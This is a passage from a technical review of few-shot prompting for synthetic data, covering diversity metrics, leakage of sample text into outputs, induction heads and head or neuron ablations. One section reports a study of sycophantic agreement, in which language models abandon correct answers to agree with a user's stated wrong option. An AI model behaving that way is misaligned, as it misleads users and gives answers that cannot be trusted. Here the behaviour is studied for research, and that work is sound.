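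| **No text from the samples returns** | Each reply fits its own complaint | Every reply blames a late parcel and ends with "Elias", though no sample mentions either |

Collapse can also hide leakage. In the experiment by Holtzman and West, the secret word had no detectable effect on the models' stock short jokes, but it did influence jokes with three or four paragraphs of setup. A guesser could match these longer jokes to their secret words 72% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek, where chance is 50%. Finding no leakage in short items therefore doesn't show that longer ones are free of it.

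### Measures for a whole dataset

Some measures of diversity are based on repeated wording. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a dataset divided by the total number of n-grams. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) uses *inter-sample n-gram frequency*, which measures how often the same three-word sequences recur in different items. A set of paraphrases can score as diverse on both measures even though every item expresses the same idea.

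*Average pairwise similarity* compares the meanings of items by taking the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. A lower value means a more diverse set. The value is hard to interpret by itself because the typical similarity between ordinary texts varies across embedding models.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, introduced *DCScore*, which estimates how many truly different items a dataset contains. If $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between items *i* and *j*, the score is

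$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates similar items. Each item gets a share between 0 and 1 that shrinks as more items resemble it. Suppose that 100 letters consist of ten copies each of ten very different letters. Each letter splits its share among ten copies, so it contributes about 0.1, and the total is about 10. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and *n* if they are all distinct. The older Vendi Score gives a similar effective number but takes longer to compute for most similarity functions.

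None of these measures compares the generated set with real data. Real complaint letters also resemble one another, so a developer has to score a real set the same way to know whether the generated one has collapsed. A set could also score as very diverse because half of it is off topic.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, built the comparison with real data into the score. *Fidelity* measures how close the generated items are to real ones, and *diversity* measures how evenly they cover the real ones. The calculation uses three averages of distances between embeddings:

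- *N* is the average distance from a generated item to its nearest real item. Several generated items can share the same nearest real item.
- *W* is the average distance when every real item has to receive its equal share of the generated ones, using the cheapest possible matching.
- $\kappa$ is the average distance between two real items drawn at random.

The scores are then

$$F = e^{-N/\kappa} \qquad D = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

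If the generated items all crowd around a few real ones, *N* is small but *W* is large, so diversity falls while fidelity stays high. Take real letters that are half about lamps and half about kettles, and put the lamp letters at 0 on a line and the kettle letters at 10, so that $\kappa$ is 5:

| Position of the generated letters | *N* | *W* | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
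| All at 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Half at 3, half at 13 | 3 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The second set contains only lamp letters, and the third covers both topics but is off target each time.

Wang and colleagues tested the diversity and fidelity scores on ten collections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles, adding one topic at a time. Diversity rose significantly in all ten collections, while fidelity changed significantly in only two. Neither score can detect leakage, and copying improves fidelity, because a generated item that copies a real one word for word is at a distance of zero from it.

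### The GSM8K seed experiment

Wang and colleagues then tested what happens when a dataset grows from too few seeds. They used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, which has about 7,400 training problems:

1. GPT-4.1 received one seed problem and wrote a similar problem with new names and a new setting.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a step-by-step solution.
3. If the answer wasn't a positive whole number, GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in the problem.

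Seven datasets of nearly equal size used between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds. With 0.1%, about seven problems had 999 rewrites each. With 10%, about 740 problems had nine each. An eighth dataset, the reference, contained one rewrite of every training problem and no originals.

Diversity rose with the number of seeds, while fidelity stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and tested it on the standard GSM8K test. The model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with dataset diversity and −0.670 with fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity wasn't statistically significant. A 3-billion-parameter model also did better with more seeds, but did fairly well even with few.

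The correlation rests on only seven datasets, and the number of seeds drives both quantities. Anything else that grew with the number of seeds would also correlate with accuracy, such as the number of original problems, which Wang and colleagues left in the datasets. Their best evidence against this explanation is the reference dataset, which had no original problems but still trained better models than the original GSM8K set did.

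The experiment also doesn't compare prompts with and without examples. Every prompt contained the same three demonstrations, each a problem followed by a rewrite of it. In one, a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May becomes a boy who sells 8 packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. The demonstrations and the instruction to write a "similar" problem both encouraged the model to reuse the seed's structure. So the result shows that reusing a few seeds many times makes poor training data, even when the model follows its instructions.

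The instruction to make each problem different couldn't prevent this, because the prompt didn't include what the model had written for the same seed in other calls. Running GPT-4.1 at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't make up for the missing seeds either.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) avoids the problem by rewriting each real item once. When a model rewrote real online posts to remove toxic content, the rewritten posts were slightly more diverse than the originals and much more diverse than conversations a model had generated freely.

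### Counting what comes from the examples

Most studies of synthetic data measure how similar the outputs are to each other, not how much of their text came from the examples. Self-Instruct came closer by using ROUGE-L to compare each generated instruction with the most similar of its 175 seeds. It also compared the seeds with its test instructions, and the average score between a seed and the most similar test instruction was 0.21 for one test set and 0.34 for another. Those two scores measure how much the tests resemble the seeds, not how much the model copied.

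In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-70B with three examples to generate coding questions. The base version repeated phrases from the examples, a clear case of leakage. Its outputs were also less diverse, with an average pairwise similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389 for the instruction-tuned version.

The copied phrases also made the questions look better. To measure realism, the researchers put each generated question among three real ones and counted how often GPT-4o failed to pick it as the worst. The base model scored higher because it was copying real text. Leakage can therefore raise realism scores, whether the judge is a model or a person.

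Translation is different because users often want reuse. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (2022) distinguishes two things an example translation can supply, the format of the task and wording for the particular sentence. One of its German sentences is a question about the risks of a vaccine called Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG, and the matching example is the same question about a drug called Sebivo. A good translation would copy everything from the example's translation except the name.

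Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, trained Qwen3-8B to reuse phrases from the past translations in its prompt. The model first listed phrases from the new sentence with their translations, taking them from similar past translations where it could, and then wrote the full translation. It beat a version without this step in about 14 of 16 subject areas, with the exact count depending on the quality measure and the number of examples. The gain didn't depend on how many past translations were in the prompt, so breaking the sentence into phrases may have helped even where there was little to copy.

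Writers of stories and product ideas want less reuse. Psychologists use "fixation" to describe people's tendency to stay close to an idea that is familiar or that they have just seen. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can do something similar within a single answer. If a model starts a list of fitness products with a device that tracks progress, many later ideas may also be about tracking, because the first idea remains in the context and works like a sample output.

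That argument is supported by an illustration, and other results suggest the opposite. El-Hajjami and Salinesi found that software requirements were more varied when a model wrote 20 per prompt than when it wrote one. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models kept returning to familiar ideas. Surprising keywords and instructions to think unconventionally made the ideas more novel, but the outputs were still too similar overall. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a finished example in the prompt.

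Examples can also make outputs more original. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scored 1,000 sample texts for novelty and put five from the top 10% in each prompt. On two creative writing and problem-solving datasets, OLMo-7B produced more novel text with these examples than with five random ones. The model seems to have imitated the examples' novelty as well as their content.

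### Clinical notes with and without examples

A hospital that wants to train a classifier often can't label enough real notes. Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, had Llama-3.1-8B write chest X-ray reports that did or didn't mention conditions such as pneumonia. They compared three kinds of prompt:

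- *Zero-shot* prompts contained instructions but no real reports.
- *Random few-shot* prompts contained five reports from a pool of 50 that the researchers had drawn at random.
- *Diverse few-shot* prompts contained five reports from a pool of 50 that represented 50 clusters of similar reports.

A clinician then tried to tell synthetic reports from real ones. The researchers also trained classifiers on 50 real reports plus a growing number of synthetic ones and measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The averages across five conditions were:

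| Added reports | Synthetic reports the clinician spotted | AUROC with all the added reports | Added reports needed to reach 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 96% | 0.90 | 176 |
| Random few-shot | 56% | 0.88 | 177 |
| Diverse few-shot | 52% | 0.94 | 112 |
| Real reports | – | 0.98 | 100 |

Both random and diverse examples made the reports look real enough that the clinician did little better than guess. But only the diverse examples made the reports more useful for training than zero-shot ones.

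This is good evidence that few-shot prompts can improve synthetic data, with two reservations. The clinician test can't distinguish a well-written report from one that copies the examples, and Lopez and colleagues didn't count shared phrases. Also, each few-shot classifier's training data included the 50 real reports used as examples, so the classifier in the diverse condition started with a better selection of real reports, which could account for some of its advantage.

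The paper also reports that the diverse few-shot text was closest to real reports in embedding similarity. The printed table doesn't support this, since it gives an average of 0.82 for both the diverse and the zero-shot reports and 0.73 for the random ones. The last two columns may be swapped, since the reverse order would fit the paper's description and the clinician's results.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt, using Llama 2 models to write text for training classifiers. They varied the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax step. In the earlier example with "Tomas", "Orla" and "Sir", the probability of "Tomas" is 72% at a temperature of 1 and over 99% at 0.2. The results were:

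| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore, zero-shot | 482 | 1,745 | 2,082 |
| DCScore, few-shot | 1,376 | 1,958 | 2,048 |
| Classifier accuracy, zero-shot | 89.1% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| Classifier accuracy, few-shot | 70.1% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

At the lowest temperature, the few-shot dataset was almost three times as diverse as the zero-shot one, whereas we would expect it to be less diverse if examples caused collapse. At the highest temperature, the two were about equally diverse. At every temperature, though, classifiers trained on the few-shot data were 17 to 19 points less accurate than those trained on the zero-shot data.

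So diversity alone can't explain how useful a dataset is. The few-shot texts could have had more wrong labels or drifted from the task, though the study doesn't settle this. The researchers noticed that outputs from the same few-shot prompt often had identical openings in this task. The people who ranked the datasets by diversity tended to ignore the openings and compare the rest of the text.

### Four causes of low diversity

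A set of similar outputs could result from the examples, the model's post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant), its favourite names and topics, or the decoding settings. Each needs a different comparison:

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Few-shot and zero-shot prompts | Model, instructions and temperature |
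| Post-training | The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model | Examples and temperature |
| Favourite names and topics | Many zero-shot outputs and human texts of the same kind | Task and length |
| Decoding settings | Low and high temperatures | Model and prompt |

Comparing zero-shot and few-shot prompts matters most, because without that comparison a developer can blame the examples for something the model does anyway. In the clinical study and the study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, examples did not generally increase or reduce diversity or usefulness. The effect depended on the task, the temperature and the choice of examples.

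A weaker test is to draw new examples for each call instead of repeating the same ones. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the average similarity of generated emails fell from 0.574 to 0.511, but that of mathematics problems rose from 0.427 to 0.463. If three fixed examples had been the main cause of the similarity, changing them should have reduced it in both cases.

The effect of post-training was more consistent. The same researchers gave three examples to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The average similarity between generated emails was 0.350 for the base version and 0.450 for the tuned one, and between mathematics problems it was 0.313 and 0.421. In 500 messages, the base version covered 19 of 20 newsgroup topics and the tuned version covered 14. The tuned version ran at a higher temperature, which should have made its outputs more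 varied, so the decoding settings can't explain the gap. Coding questions were the exception, because the base version copied from its examples on that task.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi cite an explanation that people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar text, which pushes models toward typical answers. They also note that attributed prompting (AttrPrompt) improves diversity by listing features such as domain, style and length in the prompt. Their own earlier system used that kind of control, but its data was still less diverse than real data.

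The names and topics that a model overuses are easiest to see when the prompt gives it almost nothing to copy. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of eleven. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "Elias" in 26.5% and "Mara" in 16.7%. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) also reports very similar character names across generated stories.

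The name "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, one of the few models whose data is public, and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 10.9% in the last. Post-training therefore probably contributes to the model's preference for these words, but the model's stories use them far more often than its training data does. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories.

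These habits can look like leakage. Suppose a developer's sample story has a heroine called Mara, and 20% of the generated stories also contain the name. If the same model uses "Mara" in 17% of its stories without any sample, the sample accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The swap test from the previous section would produce about the same estimate, as long as the second set of samples doesn't also use the name.

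*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that temperature and nucleus sampling, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, control how random the choice of words is but not which ideas the model expresses. The results from Llama 2 don't fully support this, because the zero-shot DCScore, which compares meanings, more than quadrupled between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.2. Most of that gain came before 0.7, so a very low temperature can cause collapse by itself, while raising a moderate one adds less diversity.

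The four causes also interact. Examples made a large difference to diversity at a temperature of 0.2 and almost none at 1.2, so a test at a single temperature could suggest either that examples matter or that they don't. A fair zero-shot comparison is also hard with base models, because they often need examples just to produce the right format. One way around this is to give the base model examples in the right format but on an unrelated subject. If its outputs on the real subject are as varied as they are with relevant examples, the content of the examples isn't what limits their variety.

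## Which features of a sample output does token copying explain?

Counts of leaked text show that a sample changed an output, but several mechanisms could produce the same count. It is easier to tell them apart in a single letter. Orla's letter has seven features that could pass to the reply to Tomas, and the mechanisms predict different things for most of them:

| Feature of Orla's letter | What token copying predicts | What other mechanisms predict | Does token copying explain it? |
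|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting name | "Orla" after "Dear" | Entrainment favours both names; a model that has identified the customer writes "Tomas" | Yes, when the reply greets Orla |
| Firm's name | "Fenwick" after "writing to" | "Harrow" | No, the reply names the right firm |
| Friday promise | The same seven words | The same promise in any words | The wording, but not always the promise |
| Misspelling | "recieve" again | The correct spelling, or new misspellings | Yes, better than anything else |
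| Order of sentences | The same order where words recur too | The same order in new words | Partly |
| Length | The same length if the last sentence recurs | A similar length in new words | Hardly |
| Tone | Nothing beyond copied phrases | The same tone in new words | No |

A misspelling repeated from the sample, such as "recieve", is the strongest evidence for token copying. Copying the sample's meaning, or inferring that the output should be badly spelled, would not explain why the model produces that particular misspelling. The main alternative explanation is that the model already tends to misspell the word that way.

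When the reply reaches "thank you for writing to", just before the firm's name, five tokens in a row match the sample, compared with one at "Dear", just before the customer's name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads specialise in long repeated prefixes and others in short ones, so both kinds should promote "Fenwick", while only the short-prefix kind should promote "Orla". Going by prefix length alone, a model should leak the firm's name more readily than the customer's, but the invented reply does the opposite. A developer who saw that pattern in real letters would have reason to suspect that something besides prefix matching affects which details leak.

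Token copying can reproduce the order of a sample to a limited extent. When an induction head matches a full stop, it makes the openings of the sample's sentences more likely, and each opening then makes the rest of its sentence more likely. This can't happen if the reply uses new wording throughout.

Some heads match more loosely. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. They found early induction heads that mostly match exact tokens and later ones that match on sound, on meaning across languages, or on position, such as the first item of one list with the first item of another. In one rhyming text, a head at "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break, so it still copied the token it found despite the loose match. A head that matched the opening of one letter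 with the opening of another could help carry over the order of the letter's parts, though Luger and colleagues didn't test letters.

Copying can also produce output that seems to require a more abstract mechanism. Researchers had models read long walks through a grid of words and name a word next to the current one, and they took success as a sign that the models had rebuilt the grid internally. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that ordinary induction heads are enough to find a valid answer, because any word that followed the current word earlier in the walk must be its neighbour. A reply with its parts in the right order is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred a template.

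Length is harder to explain by token copying. A sample ends with some marker, such as a blank line or a heading for the next example, and an induction head could promote that marker after the model copies the sample's last sentence. If the model hasn't copied that sentence, the head has nothing to match. Models have other ways to track length. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Computing line width is very different from judging how long a letter should be, but it shows that a model can measure a text's layout without copying its words.

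### "Orla" or "Tomas" after "Dear"

Suppose that Tomas signed his complaint "Yours, Tomas". Both names are then in the prompt, but "Dear" comes only before "Orla", so an induction head that matches exact tokens promotes only that name. The odds between the two names depend on three forces:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{Orla})}{p(\text{Tomas})} = d + (g_O - g_T) - r$$

Here *d* is what induction adds to the logit of "Orla", $g_O$ and $g_T$ are what entrainment adds to each name, and *r* is the lead that the rest of the model gives "Tomas" because the letter is for him. If entrainment favours both names equally, the middle term is zero. With *d* at 3, the probability of "Orla", counting only these two names, is:

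| Lead of "Tomas" from the rest of the model, *r* | Probability of "Orla" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 7 | 2% |

These numbers are made up, but they show that a model can identify the customer correctly and still greet the wrong person. At a lead of 5, a model that samples its words would address about 120 of every 1,000 letters to Orla. Software that always takes the most probable token would address all 1,000 correctly.

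Several studies suggest where *r* could come from. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways for a model to retrieve one of several entities from its context. In the letters, the model could find the name by position (the name in the last group of facts), by association (the name that came with the cracked kettle), or by a direct pointer to "Tomas". The pointer works only if the name appears in the context. Position alone would be risky in a few-shot prompt, because the finished letters and the new complaint have much the same layout.

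The state at a name also holds information about where the name belongs. Boguraev and colleagues used sentences that tied each "France" to a different subject. When they copied the state at either "France" into a later, ambiguous "France", the model became more likely to continue with the matching subject. Similarly, the state at "Orla" could carry the information that she belongs to a finished letter.

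Induction heads can use information about which context a sequence is in. Saanum and colleagues identified heads whose output encodes this information and set that output to zero. The model's predictions and its induction heads' attention both became less accurate, while zeroing the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. The study's sequences were artificial, with a fixed set of patterns, so choosing between two customers may be harder or easier.

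The published example closest to the greeting comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". They broke the model's internal state into signals that people can label and calculated which pairs of signals made each head attend to "Sally". The heads responded to any name, and separately to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal from "Sally" in the calculation of attention, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested other typical names for aunts.

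So in this model, the repeated word "Aunt" mattered, and so did the kind of name "Sally" is. A head's attention score is a sum of such terms, so one head could favour either customer. If being a name adds 2 to both scores, following "Dear" adds 3 to Orla's, and belonging to the current complaint adds 4 to Tomas's, then Tomas scores 6 against Orla's 5 and gets about 73% of the attention that the two names share. The letter's prompt has several titled names, a case that Kamath and colleagues left to future work.

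### Four tests that separate the accounts

A developer can change the samples in ways that affect only one mechanism. The baseline for each change is the leak rate with the original samples, measured with the swap test.

| Change to the prompt | Result if the model copies tokens | Result if another mechanism is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the samples and keep their meaning | The old wording disappears and the new wording appears in replies | The promise survives in wording from neither version |
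| Break the match between greetings | "Orla" leaks much less | Entrainment: the leak rate barely changes |
| Put a phrase in one of three letters, then in all three | About the same rate of reuse | Inference: far more reuse when all three letters contain it |
| Replace the names with nonsense strings | The strings still leak | Copying of meaning: leaks fall |

Paraphrasing the sample works best for testing how the model reproduces a promise. If the sample says "You'll have it sorted before the weekend", the model is copying text when its replies repeat those words, and passing on the content when they promise a repair by Friday in other words. Common phrases can recur by chance, so the paraphrase should use wording that the model rarely writes without a sample.

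Changing "Dear" to "Hello" in the sample isn't enough by itself, because the model would probably start its reply with "Hello" as well, and the match would return. The developer has to write the first word of the reply. A balanced design uses both greetings in both places:

| | Reply starts with "Dear" | Reply starts with "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample starts with "Dear"** | Match | No match |
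| **Sample starts with "Hello"** | No match | Match |

Exact prefix matching predicts more leaks in the two matching cells. Averaging over both greetings cancels any effect of the words themselves.

*The Intrusion Pathway* reports a test of this kind on individual heads. The test changed prompts of the form AB…A to CB…A, so that the token before B no longer matched the final token. Heads selected as ordinary induction heads kept between −1% and 4% of what they had added to B's logit. The heads that the study calls copying heads kept 7–26%, so most of their effect also depended on the match. A head that had added 3 points to "Orla" would add almost nothing in the first group and 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. According to the study, these ratios don't compare how much the two groups copy in absolute terms.

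Loose matching could make this test harder to interpret in larger models. If a later head treats "Hello" and "Dear" as the same kind of word, as some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do with "aunt" and "uncle", it could still make "Orla" more likely after a different greeting. A large fall in leaks would then be good evidence of exact matching, but a small fall could mean either entrainment or looser induction.

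The third test relies on the fact that a head's attention weights add up to one. If *m* positions match, each with a score *s*, and the other *n* positions score zero, the matches together get

$$\frac{m\,e^s}{m\,e^s + n}$$

of the attention. With *s* at 8 and letters of 100 tokens, one letter that contains "recieve" gives the match 97%, as in the earlier example. Three such letters give the head three matches and 297 other positions, which comes to 97% again. If only one of the three contains the misspelling, the share is still 91%, as long as the other two don't put a different word after the same cue.

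Inference predicts a much bigger difference than copying does. In the earlier calculation, misspellings in all three letters made it about 99% likely that the author wanted them. A misspelling in only one of the three would make it nearly certain that the author didn't, because in that example an author who wants misspellings puts one in every letter. The test is harder to interpret with weaker heads, because copying then also predicts a large fall. With *s* at 4, the share falls from 36% to 15% when only one letter has the word, so only a much larger fall would favour inference.

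In the fourth test, the developer replaces "Orla" with an invented string. If that string appears in an output, it can only have come from the prompt, so the test needs no zero-shot baseline. Feucht and colleagues published a version of this test using word lists, in which Llama-2-7b without its token induction heads could still copy English words but failed to copy nonsense. A nonsense name also takes more tokens, and the copy can fail at each one, so the developer should count partial copies too.

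### An opinion that passes without shared words

When a model reproduces a sample's tone or paraphrases its promises, content from the sample reaches the output without the sample's tokens. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a case of this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. In sycophantic agreement, a model drops a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added a sentence naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and kept the questions on which the model switched to that option.

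To find where the opinion entered, they patched the state at the last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and computed

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit lead of the right answer over the one the user named. The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original lead. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching began to help at around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no preference for any answer until layer 17. The opinion therefore reached the last token well before the model settled on an answer.

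In one model, a small group of heads in the earlier layers carried the signal. Patching the four strongest cut the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues call these *opinion heads*. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

They then checked whether the heads were just copying a token by having Claude Sonnet 5 describe each wrong option without its letter or any of its content words. Hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The heads' effects in this version correlated at 0.86 with their effects in the original, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. None of those ten met the criteria for an induction head, which were scores in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying, though seven other heads in the model did.

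The opinion heads seem to pass on a reference to an answer, something like "the option the user prefers". When the researchers moved these heads' output into a run on an unrelated question, it promoted the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of the later heads that retrieve answers. This fits a reference, which would lose its meaning in a new prompt, better than the answer itself, which should keep its meaning.

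The copying test alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only what a head adds directly to the logits. Early heads act mostly through later layers, so one that carried a particular token might still score low. The descriptions are better evidence, since there was no shared token for a head to copy.

The study shows that content can travel from one part of a prompt to the end without token copying. It doesn't show that a whole output can form this way, because the prompt listed the options and the later heads still had to retrieve one of them. A model replying in Orla's brisk tone has no such list to choose from. Chen and colleagues also note that they studied a single stated opinion in factual questions, not open-ended dialogue. The result makes it plausible that some other kind of head carries a sample's tone, but it doesn't identify those heads.

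### From small open models to deployed ones

Most of the circuit evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, tested on random tokens or a sentence or two, while complaints about reuse concern long outputs from much larger, instruction-tuned models.

In the eight small open models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a head's high induction score didn't predict how much the model depended on it. The highest score in each model ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But switching off the highest-scoring head had a statistically significant effect on a synthetic copying test in only three models, and a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have made up for the loss.

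Instruction tuning changes some of these mechanisms and not others. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. The heads that retrieve answers had almost the same average effect in both versions (0.117 and 0.118), while the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned version had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 for the same heads before tuning. The comparison covers one model, but it suggests that measurements on base models may describe literal retrieval fairly well and understate how strongly a tuned model responds to what a user wants, which a sample output partly conveys.

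Model size also affects how much a prompt influences the output, and the effect may appear just above the sizes that most circuit studies use. Holtzman and West put a secret word in the prompt and had models from two families, at several sizes, write stories. The smaller models leaked little or nothing, and leakage rose sharply between 8 and 12 billion parameters. If indirect influence from a sample's themes or tone follows the same pattern, a circuit study of a 7-billion-parameter model could easily miss it. The secret also leaked more from the user's message than from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Prompts of random tokens can't show this difference because they don't have these roles.

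*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it describes as Anthropic's lightweight production model. The model dates from October 2024 and is neither new nor among the largest, but it is instruction-tuned and customers used it. Researchers have found literal induction heads in it as well as in two-layer models, so larger commercial models probably have them too.

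The Aunt Sally prompt is only two sentences long, so it doesn't show how much these heads contribute to a long reply. Luger and colleagues looked at heads across ordinary text and concluded that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The head that computes line width, for example, also joins up the pieces of years and of long words. Another head, which earlier work had linked to multiple-choice answers, seems more generally to pick out whatever the model is about to mention again. That head could therefore be involved in choosing between "Orla" and "Tomas", but Luger and colleagues say their description of it isn't precise enough to test.

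They also name two gaps that matter for sample outputs. Heads that attend over long distances are less studied, and in a prompt with several long samples, "Orla" may be thousands of tokens before the new "Dear". Their method examines one pair of positions at a time, so it can't show how a head chooses among several candidates. With three sample letters and a complaint in the prompt, the head has at least four names to choose from.

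## Can copying be switched off inside the model?

If induction heads cause a model to copy Orla's name into the letter to Tomas, disabling them should keep it out. Researchers have switched off such heads in trained models, removed individual neurons, changed what a model learns during training, and given models a separate output for copying. The hard part is stopping a model from copying "Orla" while still letting it copy "Harrow Kettles" from the complaint and follow the pattern of the sample.

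### Removing induction heads

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied a related fault, in which a model repeats the same phrase over and over. They ranked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B by prefix matching on random tokens. They then took 100 texts in which the model had fallen into such a loop and switched off its strongest induction heads from the point where the repetition began.

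Removing the top 3% of heads, about 31 out of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts, but removing more brought the repetition back. Removing random heads also helped somewhat, so part of the improvement had nothing to do with induction. Doan and colleagues conclude that only a few heads are responsible for the loops. But the repetition could also have returned because removing more heads damaged the model. In other tests, they saw broken outputs when they removed induction heads, and a badly damaged model might well loop. The remaining heads could also have compensated for the ones removed.

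In a loop, the model copies its own output, with no sample in the prompt. Researchers can wait for a loop to start before they intervene. But if a reply copies "Dear Orla" from a sample, it is already wrong at the first copied word, so a developer would have to keep the induction heads off from the beginning and lose whatever else those heads do.

That cost is large. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten examples of Crosbie and Shutova's labelling task, in which "Foo" marks an item that follows a pattern and "Bar" a random one. They measured recall separately for the two kinds of item, meaning the share of each kind that the model labelled correctly. These are the changes in percentage points when they removed the top 3% of induction heads:

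| Pattern | Recall on patterned items | Recall on random items |
|---|---|---|
| X H X H | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| V D D D | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| X B V B X | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −63.2 | +18.3 |

Doan and colleagues say in their discussion that removing three or more heads caused the fall of about 75% on the letter patterns. Their table gives almost the same figures for the top 3% of heads, about 31, so it isn't clear how few heads need to be removed to cause the fall.

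Recall on patterned items also overstates the loss. Half the items were patterned and half random, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two columns. For "X H X H" that is (−76.7 + 14.5)/2, or about −31 points, and across the five patterns the loss ranges from 19 to 31 points. Part of the drop in recall therefore comes from the model answering "Bar" more often. The loss in accuracy is still far too large for a developer who put examples in the prompt because they help.

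Removing induction heads may do less damage on tasks whose answer isn't in the examples, where these heads seem to matter less. But the model might still paraphrase the unwanted content, as Llama-2-7b did when Feucht and colleagues removed its token induction heads.

### Repetition neurons

A model has far more neurons than heads, so removing neurons might do less collateral damage. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of them in its feed-forward networks. *Repetition neurons* are the ones that become more active when the model starts to repeat itself. Doan and colleagues found them in three steps:

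1. They had the model write texts until they had 1,000 that fell into a loop. The model sampled the first 10 tokens and then always took the most probable one. A text counted as a loop if a run of 10 tokens occurred three times at regular intervals within 100 tokens.
2. For each neuron, they averaged its activation (how strongly it responds) over the 30 tokens before the loop began and over the 30 tokens after.
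3. They ranked the neurons by the difference:

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

A neuron with a large difference may respond to repetition rather than cause it. To test for causation, Doan and colleagues set the top 250 neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers to zero, about 0.05% of the model's neurons each time.

Removing the neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40%, but recall on the patterned items fell by 38 to 68 points, nearly as much as when the induction heads were removed. Removing the neurons in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but recall fell by only 1.5 to 7 points. Removing those in the first fifth had almost no effect on either.

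Doan and colleagues suggest that later layers can make up for the missing middle-layer neurons when the examples already contain plenty of repeated structure. The last layers feed almost directly into the logits, so little comes after them that could compensate. This guess fits the results and would explain why the middle layers offer the better trade-off, but Doan and colleagues didn't test the compensation itself.

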